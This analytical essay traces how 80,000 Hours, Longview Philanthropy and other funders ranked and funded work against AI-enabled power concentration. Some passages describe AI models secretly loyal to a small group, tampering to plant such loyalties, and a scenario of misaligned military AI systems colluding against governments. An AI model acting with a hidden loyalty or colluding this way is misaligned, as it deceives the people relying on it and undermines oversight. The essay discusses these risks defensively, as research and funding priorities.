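The argument for scale also rests on a comparison with power-seeking AI, which was already the organisation's top problem. Some of the conditions that could let an AI system seize power could also let the people who control it do so. Like Davidson's similar argument, this doesn't show how often people in that position would try.

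Hadshar was openly uncertain that the outcome would be terrible. The profile warns of tyranny and of a ruler's moral mistakes becoming permanent policy. On the forum, however, she wrote that common sense and a dislike of a universe with "one single dominant actor" persuaded her most, and she called this "very woolly". She also asked readers not to treat the profile as a consensus view. Some researchers worry mainly about company chiefs and others about heads of state, and they disagree about whether unchecked rule by hundreds or thousands of people would count.

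The evidence that the problem is neglected is stronger. 80,000 Hours knew of a few dozen people working on the risk, not all of them full-time. As of September 2025, the only public grant round it knew of was the Future of Life Institute's, though more money was available privately. It was much less sure how solvable the problem was, because hardly anyone had tried to solve it.

The organisation gave the problem its highest rating, while labelling the profile "exploratory".

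### Second place in 2026

On 22 January 2026, Small Wars Journal's *80,000 Hours’ List of The Most Pressing World Problems* (2026) reproduced the ranking with power-seeking AI systems first, extreme power concentration second and engineered pandemics third. In early March, 80,000 Hours had the same top three in the same order on its own page, but it described AGI as possibly arriving "within the next decade", where the January copy has "as soon as 2030".

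On 17 September, the site menu above 80,000 Hours' *How to use your career to mitigate AI risk* still listed the problems in the same order, but the organisation had renamed the top one "loss of control".

Second place is an approximate ranking. In *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of its 2026 career guide, 80,000 Hours calls the top three problems "nearly tied" and says it is pretty sure that the exact order of its list is wrong in at least some ways.

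| Version | Place | Likelihood given | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable totalitarianism, 2022 | Sometimes recommended | Much lower than Caplan's 5% | It would cause immense suffering, and nobody works on it full-time |
| Stable totalitarianism, 2024 | Emerging challenge, sometimes recommended | 0.3% over about a century | It would be terrible but is less likely than other catastrophes |
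| AI-enabled power grabs, April 2025 | No rating given | None | A few people could control economies, armies and governments |
| List update, June 2025 | Near the top | "Not sure" | The problem is very neglected and may be urgent |
| Extreme power concentration, October 2025 | Highest priority | Some mechanisms "decently likely" | The potential harm is very large, and few people work on it |
| Lists from January to September 2026 | Second, nearly tied with first and third | None | Overall judgement of scale, neglectedness and solvability |

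80,000 Hours relies mainly on outside researchers and advisers to assess the three measures, and names Coefficient Giving and Forethought as examples. Forethought's staff wrote both the coup report and the full profile. The ranking is therefore weak evidence that people outside Forethought independently reached the same conclusion.

80,000 Hours estimates that about 1,000 people work on AI alignment and control, but only tens work on preventing people from using AI to concentrate power. If "tens" means between 25 and 50, then 20 to 40 people work on alignment and control for each person working on power concentration.

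80,000 Hours uses power grabs as an example of a problem that gets far less attention than it needs. It also says it would have to rank such problems lower if they became popular.

### A high rank and cautious advice

80,000 Hours gives the risk of human power grabs its highest rating, but advises most people to keep the risk in mind rather than work on it directly. For people well placed to work on it, 80,000 Hours says that doing so is "pretty likely to be your best option".

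The ranking and the advice are consistent. The ranking reflects how much good an additional person could do, while the advice also depends on whether a particular reader is likely to do that much good. 80,000 Hours says elsewhere that someone may have 100 times as much impact in a job that suits them better, so it doesn't want everybody to work on the top one or two problems.

The most obvious obstacle is a shortage of jobs. Few people work directly on preventing human power grabs, and 80,000 Hours isn't yet confident enough in any solution to direct many readers towards it. A few dozen researchers would struggle to train and supervise even a few hundred newcomers.

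There were more obvious places to work on stable totalitarianism, the lower-ranked problem. In its 2024 profile of the problem, 80,000 Hours listed research institutes and policy groups such as RAND, the Centre for the Governance of AI and Freedom House. Most worked on it only indirectly, but they were established employers doing related work.

The other reason for caution is that efforts to prevent power concentration could make it worse. 80,000 Hours describes several ways this could happen:

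- People who hope to gain from concentrated power could organise against the proposed safeguards.
- Published research on how a small group could take over might give someone the idea, or a plan.
- People who believe that everyone else is trying to seize power might try to get there first.
- A measure that weakens one powerful group might help another.

It recommends that people work on something else if they lack good judgement about these dangers and have nobody to advise them. It also suggests less hostile language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". The profile's title changed from the second term to the first between April and October 2025, though the archive still files it under "AI-enabled power grabs". It also recommends favouring work that would be hard for someone plotting a coup to misuse. For example, a test for hidden loyalties is safer than a detailed description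 of how to stage a coup.

The argument is plausible, but 80,000 Hours gives no example of such work backfiring. The argument also applies to the organisation's own publications. Ranking the problem second draws attention to it, and the first item on the profile's reading list is the coup report, which describes several routes to power in detail. 80,000 Hours evidently thinks that raising awareness among people who would resist a takeover is worth the risk of giving ideas to people who would attempt one. It may well be right, since the heads of AI companies probably already know that AI could make them powerful.

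Keeping the risk in mind is most useful to people who already work at AI companies or on AI policy. Tightening security at an AI company, for instance, slows the spread of its technology, which concentrates power a little. It also makes it harder for insiders to tamper with the models. 80,000 Hours expects the overall effect to be good, but someone who had never considered power concentration might not notice the tradeoff.

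For those who do want to work on the problem directly, it recommends four kinds of work:

- *Law-following AI*: train AI systems to obey the law and other constraints.
- *Alignment audits and systems integrity*: check models for hidden goals and protect the development process from tampering.
- *AI tools for reasoning and coordination*: help people understand what is happening and protect their common interests.
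- *Policies that distribute power over AI*: develop and argue for wider access to AI, more transparency about its abilities and uses, and protection for whistleblowers.

The policy work is the least well defined. The first two kinds of work mostly address deliberate seizures of power, and the AI tools address epistemic interference. On the forum, Hadshar pointed out that people often work on measures that help with only one route, and that nobody has established which route matters most. She suggested that transparency about who uses which AI systems, and with how much computing power, might help against all of them.

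### Objections to working on the problem

80,000 Hours answers five objections in the full profile. One is that work on the problem could backfire. Another is that concentrated power could reduce other risks, because a company without competitors would have less reason to neglect safety, a single dominant country would have no equal to fight, and fewer people would have access to AI that could help them build bioweapons.

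The organisation replies that regulation, international agreements and better safety research could reduce these dangers without a dictatorship. It also distinguishes a world where one group already holds power from the struggle to gain it, when rivals who expect the winner to control everything may take much greater risks with AI, including with its safety. It concludes that the net effect on other risks is unclear.

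A third objection, which 80,000 Hours doesn't find very convincing, is that life under concentrated power might be quite good. On this view, AI could create so much wealth that almost everyone would live better than today's richest people, if the rulers allowed it. Rulers who could never lose power would also have less reason to censor and torture. One reason 80,000 Hours doubts this is that people willing to seize power may have other bad traits.

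One commenter on Hadshar's announcement considered a version of this argument decisive. The commenter argued that people's selfish wants grow much more slowly than the resources of a galaxy, so a ruler with that much could be generous while giving up very little. This assumes that the ruler doesn't want other people to suffer. Althaus worries about sadists and fanatics who do. In his pilot survey, 22% of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that people should create hell to punish sinners if it didn't already exist.

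The last two objections are that the problem may solve itself and that it may be impossible to solve. It may solve itself if AI never becomes powerful enough to enable a power grab, if competitors keep up with the leader, or if voters and existing institutions defend their power. It may be impossible to solve if one developer gains such an overwhelming lead that nobody else has any say in what happens next. 80,000 Hours replies to both objections that nobody yet knows which of these outcomes will occur. This uncertainty is a good reason to investigate the problem, but a weaker reason to rank it above problems with better evidence.

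The most direct criticism of the recommendations came from a forum commenter named Michael. He called the profile solid but objected that it didn't even consider his preferred solution, a ban on superintelligence until people know how to make it safe.

Hadshar replied that AI might create dangerous concentrations of power well before it reached superintelligence. A ban might therefore have to cover AGI too, which could mean stopping AI development fairly soon. This is a reason to broaden the ban, or to doubt that governments would accept it, but it doesn't explain why the profile left a ban out.

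The 2024 profile of stable totalitarianism gives a better reason for caution about a ban. Somebody has to enforce a ban, and 80,000 Hours warned that international institutions with the power to monitor and stop dangerous technology could themselves fall under a dictator's control. A ban could remove the tool that a future dictator would need most but create an institution that a dictator would want to control.

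The organisation's staff have since written favourably about the possibility of stopping development. Wiblin (2026), in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, argued in November that the US government could easily stop a race to superintelligence if this were its top priority. He wrote that only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence, and that they need tens of billions of dollars' worth of extremely complex machines. His article is for people who can't change careers, and he thinks public pressure could affect the outcome more than the AI companies could. He was writing about catastrophic AI risk in general, so the article isn't a direct answer to Michael.

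### Effects on careers

80,000 Hours tries to divide its own effort roughly in line with its ranking, and its podcast shows some sign of this. By the end of July 2026, it had filed 14 items under AI-enabled power grabs: one profile, two blog posts and 11 podcast episodes. The episodes all date from October 2025 or later, an average of slightly more than one a month.

The count is rough. It includes interviews whose titles suggest they are mainly about other subjects, such as one with the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio on building safe superintelligence, and it leaves out the early 2025 interview with Davidson, which was entirely about power grabs.

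That missing interview contributed to the clearest known career effect, Alfie Lamerton's switch to working on secret loyalties. The switch shows that 80,000 Hours can influence what someone works on, but Lamerton credited the interview and the coup report, not the ranking.

80,000 Hours has stories of people who changed direction after its advice on older priorities. In its career guide, it describes introducing Neel Nanda to AI safety researchers when he was a mathematics student who expected to go into finance. Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher, later supported Forethought. The guide has no comparable story about power concentration, which is unsurprising because the problem reached the top of the organisation's list only in 2025.

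People who want to move into the field have support besides Forethought's form. In the comments on *New 80k problem profile*, a Coefficient Giving employee invited people with plans in this area to apply for career transition funding. 80,000 Hours also offers free individual advice. It doesn't say in any of these articles how many people it has advised about power concentration, how many jobs it has listed, or how many readers have moved into the field.

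80,000 Hours' estimates of the size of the field are too vague to show whether it grew. It put the number of people working in the field at "a few dozen" in the full profile, "a handful" on the March 2026 list and "tens" in the career guide. If the number had doubled from 30 to 60, "a few dozen" and "tens" could both still have been correct.

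## Longview Philanthropy's 2026 call for proposals

In 2026 Longview Philanthropy followed the Future of Life Institute in running a public grant round on power concentration. Applications closed on 2 July. The round offered money for projects and, unlike the institute's programme, for individuals who wanted to move into the field.

Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018, and it now makes grants on AI and on nuclear weapons policy. Michael Aird directs its AI grantmaking. The staff page lists leads for AI security and technical AI governance but none for power concentration, so that subject may still have been new to Longview.

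### Grants and career funding

Longview expected a typical grant to be $100,000 to $2 million a year for 6 to 18 months. A project at the top of both ranges would receive $3 million, six times the most that the Future of Life Institute had expected to give one project. Longview would also consider proposals outside the range, and larger renewals for projects that showed signs of success. Companies could apply as well as charities and universities, but they had to make the results freely available and could not use the grant to earn a profit.

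Applicants described their project in 300 words, while the institute had allowed eight pages. A short form suits a funder that wants useful results within months, but it leaves little room to explain how a project would work, let alone how someone might misuse it. Longview probably had to rely heavily on track records and follow-up questions.

The second track, career funding, was for people without a definite project. It could pay for:

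- a course buy-out, which compensates a university for releasing a lecturer from teaching
- a post-doc or sabbatical
- training or independent study
- a stipend during a change of career, plus expenses such as travel and books

Longview expected most of this funding to last about three months, but it would support strong applicants for 6 to 12 months if they had a good plan. It hoped to hear from economists, legal scholars, investigative journalists, former military officers and civil servants, and people who might found an organisation. Applicants had to write 200 words on their motivation, 200 on how they would spend the time and 100 on what they might do next.

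The last question was probably the hardest, given the shortage of jobs that 80,000 Hours had described. Three months of study wouldn't create more jobs, but the grants also paid for new teams and organisations, which could. There were some openings in neighbouring fields too. When the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Power Concentration* listing advertised the grants, the same site had a vacancy at the AI company Anthropic to work on AI and the rule of law.

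Forethought's earlier offer to newcomers included consulting contracts and visits to its Oxford offices. Longview's career track was open to more kinds of people and came with published terms. The track was not specific to power concentration, since Longview's *Request for Proposals* on digital minds, which closed on 24 July, also included career development fellowships.

### No public total and no public awards

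Longview did not publish a total budget for the call, and it had announced no awards by late November 2026. The total is hard to estimate from the typical grant size, because ten one-year grants could cost $1 million or $20 million.

Longview's 2026 call omits a budget by choice, since Longview has published one for other work. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, its call for devices that could help enforce rules on AI chips, lists a planned budget of $2 million to $10 million.

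The lack of announced awards has more ordinary explanations. The Future of Life Institute took more than eight months after its deadline to publish its awards, and on the same schedule Longview would not publish its own until March 2027. Longview also assesses proposals as they arrive, so it may already have made some grants without announcing them.

Longview may never publish a full list of grants from the call. It pays for grants through the donors it advises or from its own funds, one of which is private. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, that fund supported 18 organisations in its first nine months, and Longview offers the report on its spending to people considering giving more than $100,000. Without a total or a list of recipients, outsiders cannot tell whether the call was the largest programme on the subject so far or which of its priorities received money.

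### How Longview thinks power could become concentrated

Longview Philanthropy argues that within five years AI might control a large share of office work and scientific research, most government functions and market decisions, autonomous weapons, surveillance, the news and culture people consume, and a great deal of money. It describes three mechanisms by which this control could, but need not, end up with a small group.

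It calls the first *coalition substitution*, in which AI replaces the employees, soldiers, judges and intelligence officers who could have refused to cooperate. The second is exclusive access, in which the people in charge of the best AI could keep it to themselves and control its most important uses, such as in the armed forces and the courts.

The third mechanism is a model with a *singular loyalty*, meaning that it puts the interests of one person or small group, its *principal*, above everyone else's and obeys the law only when that helps the principal. The loyalty can be open or secret. A secretly loyal model might never do anything dramatic, but if thousands of banks and ministries used it, it could make millions of decisions that slightly favor the principal, such as ranking the principal's bid higher in a tender or recommending worse loan terms for a rival.

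These mechanisms closely resemble the three risk factors in Forethought's coup report, which probably influenced Longview. The main difference is that Longview's mechanisms do not require a coup. A company could gain power through millions of small commercial decisions without confronting a government.

Longview argues that the resulting regime could last because AI could protect it from its leader's death, foreign intervention and rebellion. 80,000 Hours made the same argument about stable totalitarianism in 2024. Longview concludes that a global regime could last for many generations.

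This is the most speculative part of the case. 80,000 Hours had given an attempt at permanent rule only a 5% chance of success. Longview's claim is easier to accept because it stops short of permanence, but Longview does not say how far its confidence would have to fall before the problem stopped being a priority.

### Twelve priority areas

Longview listed twelve areas, in no order of priority, and said it was less likely to fund anything outside them. The table sorts them roughly by whose power the work would limit.

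| Area | Whose power it would mainly limit | Work Longview suggested |
|---|---|---|
| Foundational research | Anyone's | Models of the threat and designs for new institutions |
| Situation monitoring | Companies and governments | Tracking secret or informal agreements between them |
| AI integrity and secret loyalties | Company insiders and hostile states | Ways to detect loyalties and prevent tampering |
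| Frontier company policies | Companies and the governments they supply | Public limits on what companies provide to governments |
| Law-following AI | Companies and governments | Answers to hard legal cases, and ways to make models obey the law |
| Oversight of AI in government | Governments | Record-keeping, purchasing rules and tools for legislatures and courts |
| Autonomous weapons | Governments and military insiders | Chains of command without excessive central control |
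| Mass surveillance | Governments | Model laws and disclosure of data purchases |
| Political economy | Anyone's | New forms of taxation and alternatives to nationalising AI |
| AI tools for citizens | Anyone's | Tools for public deliberation and tests of models' accuracy |
| Computing power in democracies | Authoritarian states | Research on where countries build data centres |
| Field-building | Anyone's | Training, events, books and podcasts |

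Foundational research, monitoring and field-building are expected priorities for a subject with a few dozen researchers. Monitoring is the most concrete of the three. Longview wanted people to collect public evidence and analyse legal documents to find out, for instance, whether a government was pressing an AI company into an agreement that both wanted to keep secret.

The surveillance area depends least on future technology. Governments and businesses already collect more data than they can analyse, and Longview thinks near-total surveillance may be possible today in advanced economies. It wanted laws requiring governments to disclose what they buy from commercial data brokers, and ways to gain the security benefits of surveillance without making it easy to watch judges or protesters.

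Longview was more interested in future weapons with much more autonomy than in current debates about the laws of war. As AI takes over more military decisions, fewer people are left who could refuse an order, and each becomes a more attractive target for bribery or hacking. Better chains of command would help with this, but they would help less with a danger Cotra described in June, in which misaligned AI systems running the American and Chinese armed forces cooperate against both governments.

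The political economy area covers slower changes, such as the gradual disempowerment that could follow if governments came to depend on income from AI. A sudden economic shock could also lead a country to nationalise AI development, which might calm the public but would give control of the technology to whoever ran the state.

In the area on computing power, Longview wants democracies to stay well ahead of authoritarian rivals, but more computing power also strengthens the companies and governments that most of the other areas are meant to restrain. Longview partly avoids this conflict by preferring to spread the capacity across several allied democracies.

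### Detecting secret loyalties

Longview wanted defences against secret loyalties planted by a hostile state as well as by a small group inside an AI company. It suggested one that uses *hashes*, which Forethought's report also recommended. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one of the billions of numbers in a model produces a different code. A company could register the hash of an audited model with an independent body. A ministry would then calculate the hash of its own copy before installing it, and a mismatch would show that the copy was not the model the auditors had checked.

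This catches tampering after the audit, but not a loyalty that someone planted during training, because the registered model would already contain it. For that problem, Longview suggested logs of the training data and process that auditors can inspect, and limits on who can change the data or the model. Companies could also disclose how they use their computing power, since a secret training run might otherwise go unnoticed. Red teams, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would then test the defences.

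Most of these measures are ordinary security practice, so researchers can start work on them before anyone has built a sophisticated secret loyalty. Longview warned that a state could also use them to control how companies train models. If a president's office ran the registry, for example, it could refuse to register models it disliked.

### Deciding what the law requires

Longview considers law-following AI only partly a technical problem. Somebody also has to decide what a model should do when an order looks legal but a court would probably strike it down.

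Suppose a minister tells an AI system in the tax office to audit 5,000 people and gives a plausible reason. The system notices that all 5,000 donated to the opposition. If it refuses only orders that are obviously illegal, the audits go ahead. If it refuses whenever it predicts that a judge would object, it overrules an elected government based on a prediction that will sometimes be wrong. Longview also asked what a model should do about an order that is legal under domestic law but breaks international law, causes mass harm or concentrates power.

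On the Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested giving AI systems a duty, as human officials often have, to follow the law and their organisation's rules over the commands of a president or chief executive, and to report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Reporting avoids some of the difficulty with refusal because a human can judge the doubtful cases. The reports would go to several people because a single recipient might be part of the plot.

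Longview invited proposals for such a reporting system in government. False alarms could be a serious problem. If, to use invented figures, a government's AI agents handled 10 million requests a year and wrongly reported one in a thousand, inspectors would receive 10,000 false reports and could easily miss the few real ones. A higher threshold would reduce false reports, but someone who knew the threshold could divide an illegal plan into requests that each stayed below it.

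### Overseeing AI in government

Longview thought government use of AI would probably have the highest stakes, and wanted legislatures, courts and watchdogs to keep up as AI agents took over officials' work.

The call's most practical suggestion was to treat chat logs and the step-by-step records of AI agents as official records that a government must keep. This could make some abuses easier to prove, because a minister's improper order to an AI system would leave a record that a spoken order to a person would not, provided that nobody can delete the log. Because such logs would also contain a great deal about ordinary citizens and officials, Longview wanted restrictions on their use and judicial control over access.

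Other proposals could cover purchasing rules, AI tools that help legislators examine the work of defence and intelligence services, or training for inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside government agencies. Longview also mentioned *structured transparency*, which lets an auditor check a particular fact without seeing all the data behind it. For instance, an auditor might confirm that an intelligence agency had not searched for any member of parliament, without learning whom it had searched for.

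A leader who controls the agencies may refuse to cooperate, so oversight of this kind works best if it becomes law while the executive still accepts limits. Similarly, Longview planned to concentrate on democracies because it considers authoritarian governments' use of AI much harder to influence.

### What Longview would not fund

Longview ruled out partisan proposals and attempts to influence elections. It wanted work specifically on AI-enabled extreme power concentration, not on related subjects such as general AI safety, existing inequality or general technology policy. Applicants had to identify a specific way AI could concentrate power, or a defence against it. The defence did not have to involve AI, since many ordinary checks and balances would help.

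Longview also asked applicants to assume at least that the AI trends of mid-2026 would continue for the rest of the decade, and to take seriously the possibility of AI that beats the best human experts at nearly all mental work. These conditions are narrower than the Future of Life Institute's. OpenMined, which received the institute's largest grant for a plan to help publishers charge AI companies for their content, would probably have struggled to meet them with that plan.

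The ban on partisan work is sensible for a charity, but it may shift grants towards research on companies and away from research on governments. A study of how a sitting president might escape control is much more likely to look partisan than a study of how an AI company's chief executive might do so, however careful the researchers are. Longview acknowledged the wider problem when it asked applicants to consider how others might politicise their work.

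### Did an estimate prompt this call?

Davidson's 10% estimate for a coup in the United States was public well before the call. nonplus posted the 23% estimate on 26 November 2026, almost five months after the deadline, so it could have influenced Longview only if someone there had seen it privately.

Longview cited neither figure and gave no overall probability. It wrote that "we lack detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold," but thought steps that are hard to reverse could plausibly occur within five years. In the forum post that launched the call, a Longview AI programme officer also gave no number when describing power concentration as possibly one of the most important and neglected problems in the world.

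In its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June, the Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters how likely the ten largest economies were to slide into authoritarianism. For many questions, it asked for separate answers under different assumptions about AI progress, which helps to show how much of a risk comes from AI. But democratic backsliding is much broader than extreme power concentration, so such forecasts would not have given Longview the detail it lacked.

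People in the field had already set this priority without estimating the risk separately. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* (2026) covers 59 people who attended a small meeting on existential risk. In February, 43 of them said that the community should put more resources into addressing AI-enabled human takeover, the strongest agreement on any risk in the survey. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, but the organisers did not ask how much of that came from human takeover. One respondent said their answers mainly reflected which issues seemed most neglected.

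The survey is weak evidence about AI safety researchers in general. In the comments, one critic objected that the organisers had invited people with similar views and recommended memos in favour of this priority. An organiser replied that attendees had voted heavily for such memos themselves, and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. The critic also suspected that some people had asked for more of everything, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the average answer on misaligned AI takeover slightly favoured fewer resources. There is no sign that Longview relied on the survey, but it shows that demand for such work existed before the call.

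Longview would probably have acted the same way if Davidson had estimated 5% or 20%, because its claims about plausibility, lasting harm and neglect would have held at either figure. An estimate hundreds of times lower might have mattered, but nobody at Longview seems to have believed the risk was that low.

Longview may still have used private estimates. Its mid-2026 job advertisement, *US AI Policy Grantmaker*, sought people who could carry out expected-value analyses, which multiply the size of each possible outcome by its probability. Such staff could easily have roughly estimated the risk before spending millions of dollars on it. Another possible explanation for the timing is that Longview was "rapidly scaling" its grantmaking, according to the same advertisement. A funder with more money to spend can add new subjects without becoming more worried about any of them, and the digital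 minds call closed only three weeks later.

### What a number could have changed

In its list, Longview includes both company chiefs and heads of state without saying which deserves more money. Researchers disagree about these two groups in *New 80k problem profile*. An estimate of how likely each route to power is might have affected how Longview divided the money.

On the more likely reading of nonplus's estimate, company leaders acting without a head of government account for 8 of the 23 percentage points, and all other routes, most of which involve a head of government, account for 15. Removing one hundredth of the company risk would lower the total by 0.08 points, while removing one hundredth of the rest would lower it by 0.15. If Longview had known and accepted this estimate, it would have had reason to expect nearly twice as much risk reduction from the second kind of project for the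 same money.

That advantage disappears if the company project is twice as effective, and nobody can yet judge how effective such projects are to within a factor of two. An AI company may adopt a new security measure within months, while a law on government records can take years and then fail. Longview could therefore have accepted the estimate and still reasonably spent more on company projects.

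The finer details of nonplus's estimate might have mattered more. One of its two largest routes to a power grab is an alliance between a democratic head of government and a leading AI company. Longview's plans for monitoring and for company policies both touch on such alliances, but it did not make them a separate priority area. The other large route is an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI. Longview's priority area on computing power addresses this directly, though it suggested only research and analysis there. Someone who trusted the estimate might have wanted more work on both routes.

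It could still influence some of the spending. A six-month grant that began in September 2026 would end in February 2027, and Longview would then have to decide which projects to renew or expand.

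## Coefficient Giving and other large funders as comparison cases

If estimates of human power grab risk were affecting funding, Coefficient Giving would be a likely place to see it, because it is by far the largest funder of AI safety and Davidson and Finnveden worked there while they researched the coup report. But it has no known grant programme for power concentration.

### Where the subject would fit at Coefficient Giving

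Web searches for Coefficient's name with "power concentration", "concentration of power", "AI-enabled power grabs" and "Forethought grant" found no programme dedicated to the subject. The searches did not cover its grants database, so Coefficient may well have funded work on it.

Coefficient Giving's *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*, a 2026 job advertisement, lists AI teams for technical safety research, governance and policy, capacity building, and special projects in case advanced AI arrives soon. The lack of a team for power concentration is weak evidence of Coefficient's priorities, because it mostly divides its AI work by method rather than by threat and has no team for AI takeover either.

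Coefficient runs open calls on narrow subjects. In June 2026 it offered $10–30 million for work on global health in an era of transformative AI, according to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026). The low end of that range is nearly twice what the Future of Life Institute spent on power concentration.

Of Coefficient's calls for proposals, the one on AI governance, which closed on 25 January 2026, came closest to covering human power grabs, though it didn't specifically request work on them. Applicants could propose work on technical governance, government policy, company policy, international governance, law, and strategic analysis. The call's two examples of catastrophic harm were malicious people misusing advanced AI and humans losing control of it. A president who used AI to stage a coup would fit the first example, and an applicant could have proposed a study of coups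 as strategic analysis. The slower economic routes to power concentration fit less well, since they don't require anyone to be malicious.

A July 2025 copy of the call opens with the same description of the harms. Between then and January, Davidson gave his 10% estimate on AXRP and 80,000 Hours published its full profile, but Coefficient did not add power concentration to its examples. This is weak evidence of indifference, because funders seldom rewrite a call that is already open.

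Coefficient closed the call because it wanted its staff to look for important gaps themselves. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (May 2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads its governance team, gave examples of missing projects, including a credible scorecard for AI companies, better ways to verify agreements, and more independent auditors. Power concentration was not among his examples, but he said there were dozens of others.

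The wording closest to "power concentration" is in Coefficient Giving's June 2026 job advertisement, *Research Officer / Senior Researcher / Research Director (GCR)*. It sought researchers to study physical technologies, such as nanotechnology and self-replicating machines, that could give "a durable advantage to a small set of actors" or lock in bad outcomes. The advertisement offered no grants. Another researcher would help decide which areas deserved a new team, so Coefficient could still create one for power concentration.

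### Support under other headings

Coefficient helps some people who work on power grab risk, for instance by recommending Forethought to other donors. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger praised Forethought as a home for big-picture AI research and wrote that Coefficient could support such work "in some cases", but he didn't specify which.

Coefficient's AI information security grants probably help too. The work includes preventing people from poisoning or sabotaging AI systems, which would also make it harder for an insider to plant a secret loyalty. Longview asked for much the same work in its power concentration call, so the same project could count as power concentration work at Longview and security work at Coefficient.

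Berger's letter also suggests why a belief about risk might not lead to grants. Davidson, Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, who had all worked on big-picture AI strategy, left in 2025. Berger wrote that Coefficient increasingly needed researchers who could turn such work into a funding plan, and that there is a large gap between a good theoretical paper and such a plan. Coefficient's leaders could have accepted Davidson's 10% estimate and still had nobody free to design a programme.

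Staff time is scarce at Coefficient Giving, where each grantmaker is responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. Someone who spent a year running the same programme as the Future of Life Institute's would have granted about half that. In its governance call, Coefficient also preferred to leave projects smaller than $200,000 a year to other funders. A funder this large is not well suited to supporting a field of a few dozen people, however likely a coup is.

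A commenter on Muehlhauser's post doubted that grantmaking had to be so slow, pointing out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary reviewers who distribute millions of dollars after a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that answering applications takes much less time than working out what is missing and finding someone to found it. Grantmaking on power concentration probably requires more of that slower work, because so few organisations exist that could apply.

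In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), an interview, Berger described Coefficient's early reasoning about AI safety as "a low probability, but a really big outcome". A funder that reasons this way doesn't need an estimate as high as 10% to act. When Smith asked why Coefficient didn't invest in American democracy, Berger said that it did, but that it didn't spend more partly because the subject was "not as neglected" as others.

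He was talking about democracy in general, which has many defenders. Very few people work on AI-enabled coups, so preventing them scores much higher on neglectedness. The lack of a dedicated programme is therefore more likely due to a shortage of staff, or to how Coefficient labels its grants, than to a low estimate of the risk.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's freedom and fairness tracks

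The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, did create separate tracks that address concentrated power. In 2024 it added a freedom track and a fairness track to its grant round, each with reviewers who focus on that value. The fund can consider every eligible application in both tracks as well as the main one.

For its freedom track, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process Tracks* defines a free society as one where people can pursue their goals without arbitrary interference from the powerful. It describes AI as a "force-multiplier for those who wish to control others". The fairness track is more about economic and social advantage, including the danger that AI helps people who already have it make their position permanent. Both tracks can cover extreme power concentration, but they also cover much milder problems. For example, a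 project against ordinary police surveillance could suit the freedom track even if nobody was trying to seize the state.

The fund separated the tracks because some values become associated with the left or the right, and reviewers looking for bipartisan agreement may then neglect them even when they would benefit everyone. Longview later responded to the same problem by ruling out partisan proposals instead.

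The fund gave no probability of a coup, and it created the tracks the year before Davidson's first public estimate. Its argument was about which values reviewers overlook, so a higher or lower chance of a coup would have made little difference to it.

### Humanity AI

On 14 October 2025, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, launched a coalition called Humanity AI and pledged $500 million over five years. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025) described their aim as reducing AI developers' control over the technology.

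John Palfrey, president of the MacArthur Foundation, said the stakes were "too high to defer decisions to a handful of companies", which sounds very close to the Future of Life Institute's case for its own programme. But democracy is only one of five priorities in MacArthur's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, alongside education, culture, labour and security.

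The pledge averages $100 million a year, about 18 times the Future of Life Institute's awards in total. It covers both the ten foundations' own grants and grants from a shared fund. The foundations didn't say how much they would have spent on these subjects anyway.

The shared fund made its first awards in May 2026. The headline figure in Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* includes $10 million for a grant call that had not yet opened. Of the remaining $8 million, $5 million went to ten organisations in grants of $500,000 each, and $3 million went to AI Civics, a project that begins with community discussions in libraries about AI.

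Several recipients try to restrain powerful institutions. The AI Now Institute works on accountability for AI's effects on labour, climate and government, and the Pulitzer Center supports journalists who report on AI. Another grant helps colleges decide how to adopt AI. None of the short grant descriptions mentions coups or permanent rule. Most of these projects would probably not have qualified for Longview's call, which excluded general technology policy.

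The foundations didn't use an estimate of catastrophic risk to explain either the pledge or the first grants. Ford cited Pew Research Center findings that half of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and that 55% wanted more control over how it is used in their own lives. Large funders can therefore object to a few companies controlling AI without any view on how likely a coup is. They may then fund quite different work, because public concern about AI is a good reason to hold meetings in libraries but gives little guidance on how to detect secret loyalties.

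### How small the dedicated sums are

In the summer of 2026, *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* listed 11 funders and what each had spent or expected to spend on AI safety. The listed spending totals about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026. Many of the amounts are best guesses, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another, but the totals are good enough for a rough comparison. The Coefficient figures come from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

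| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's fundraising | 12 months | $5.2 million |
| Future of Life Institute's awards on power concentration | 2024 call, awards published in 2025 | About $5.6 million |
| Humanity AI's first shared grants | May 2026 | $8 million |
| Coefficient's grant to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation | 2026 | $160 million |
| Coefficient's commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building | August 2026 | $352 million |
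| AI safety giving by 11 funders | 2025 | About $550 million |
| AI safety giving by the same funders | Expected for 2026 | About $1.8 billion |

The Future of Life Institute's awards equal about 1% of the 2025 total. Coefficient committed that much about every 12 hours in August 2026. Longview hasn't published a total for its call, but if it spent $20 million, that would also be about 1% of the year's expected giving.

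A small share of funding doesn't show that funders think the risk is small. If 40 people worked on power concentration and each cost $250,000 a year, an invented but plausible figure, the whole field would cost $10 million a year. Another $100 million would achieve little until there were more people and organisations to spend it.

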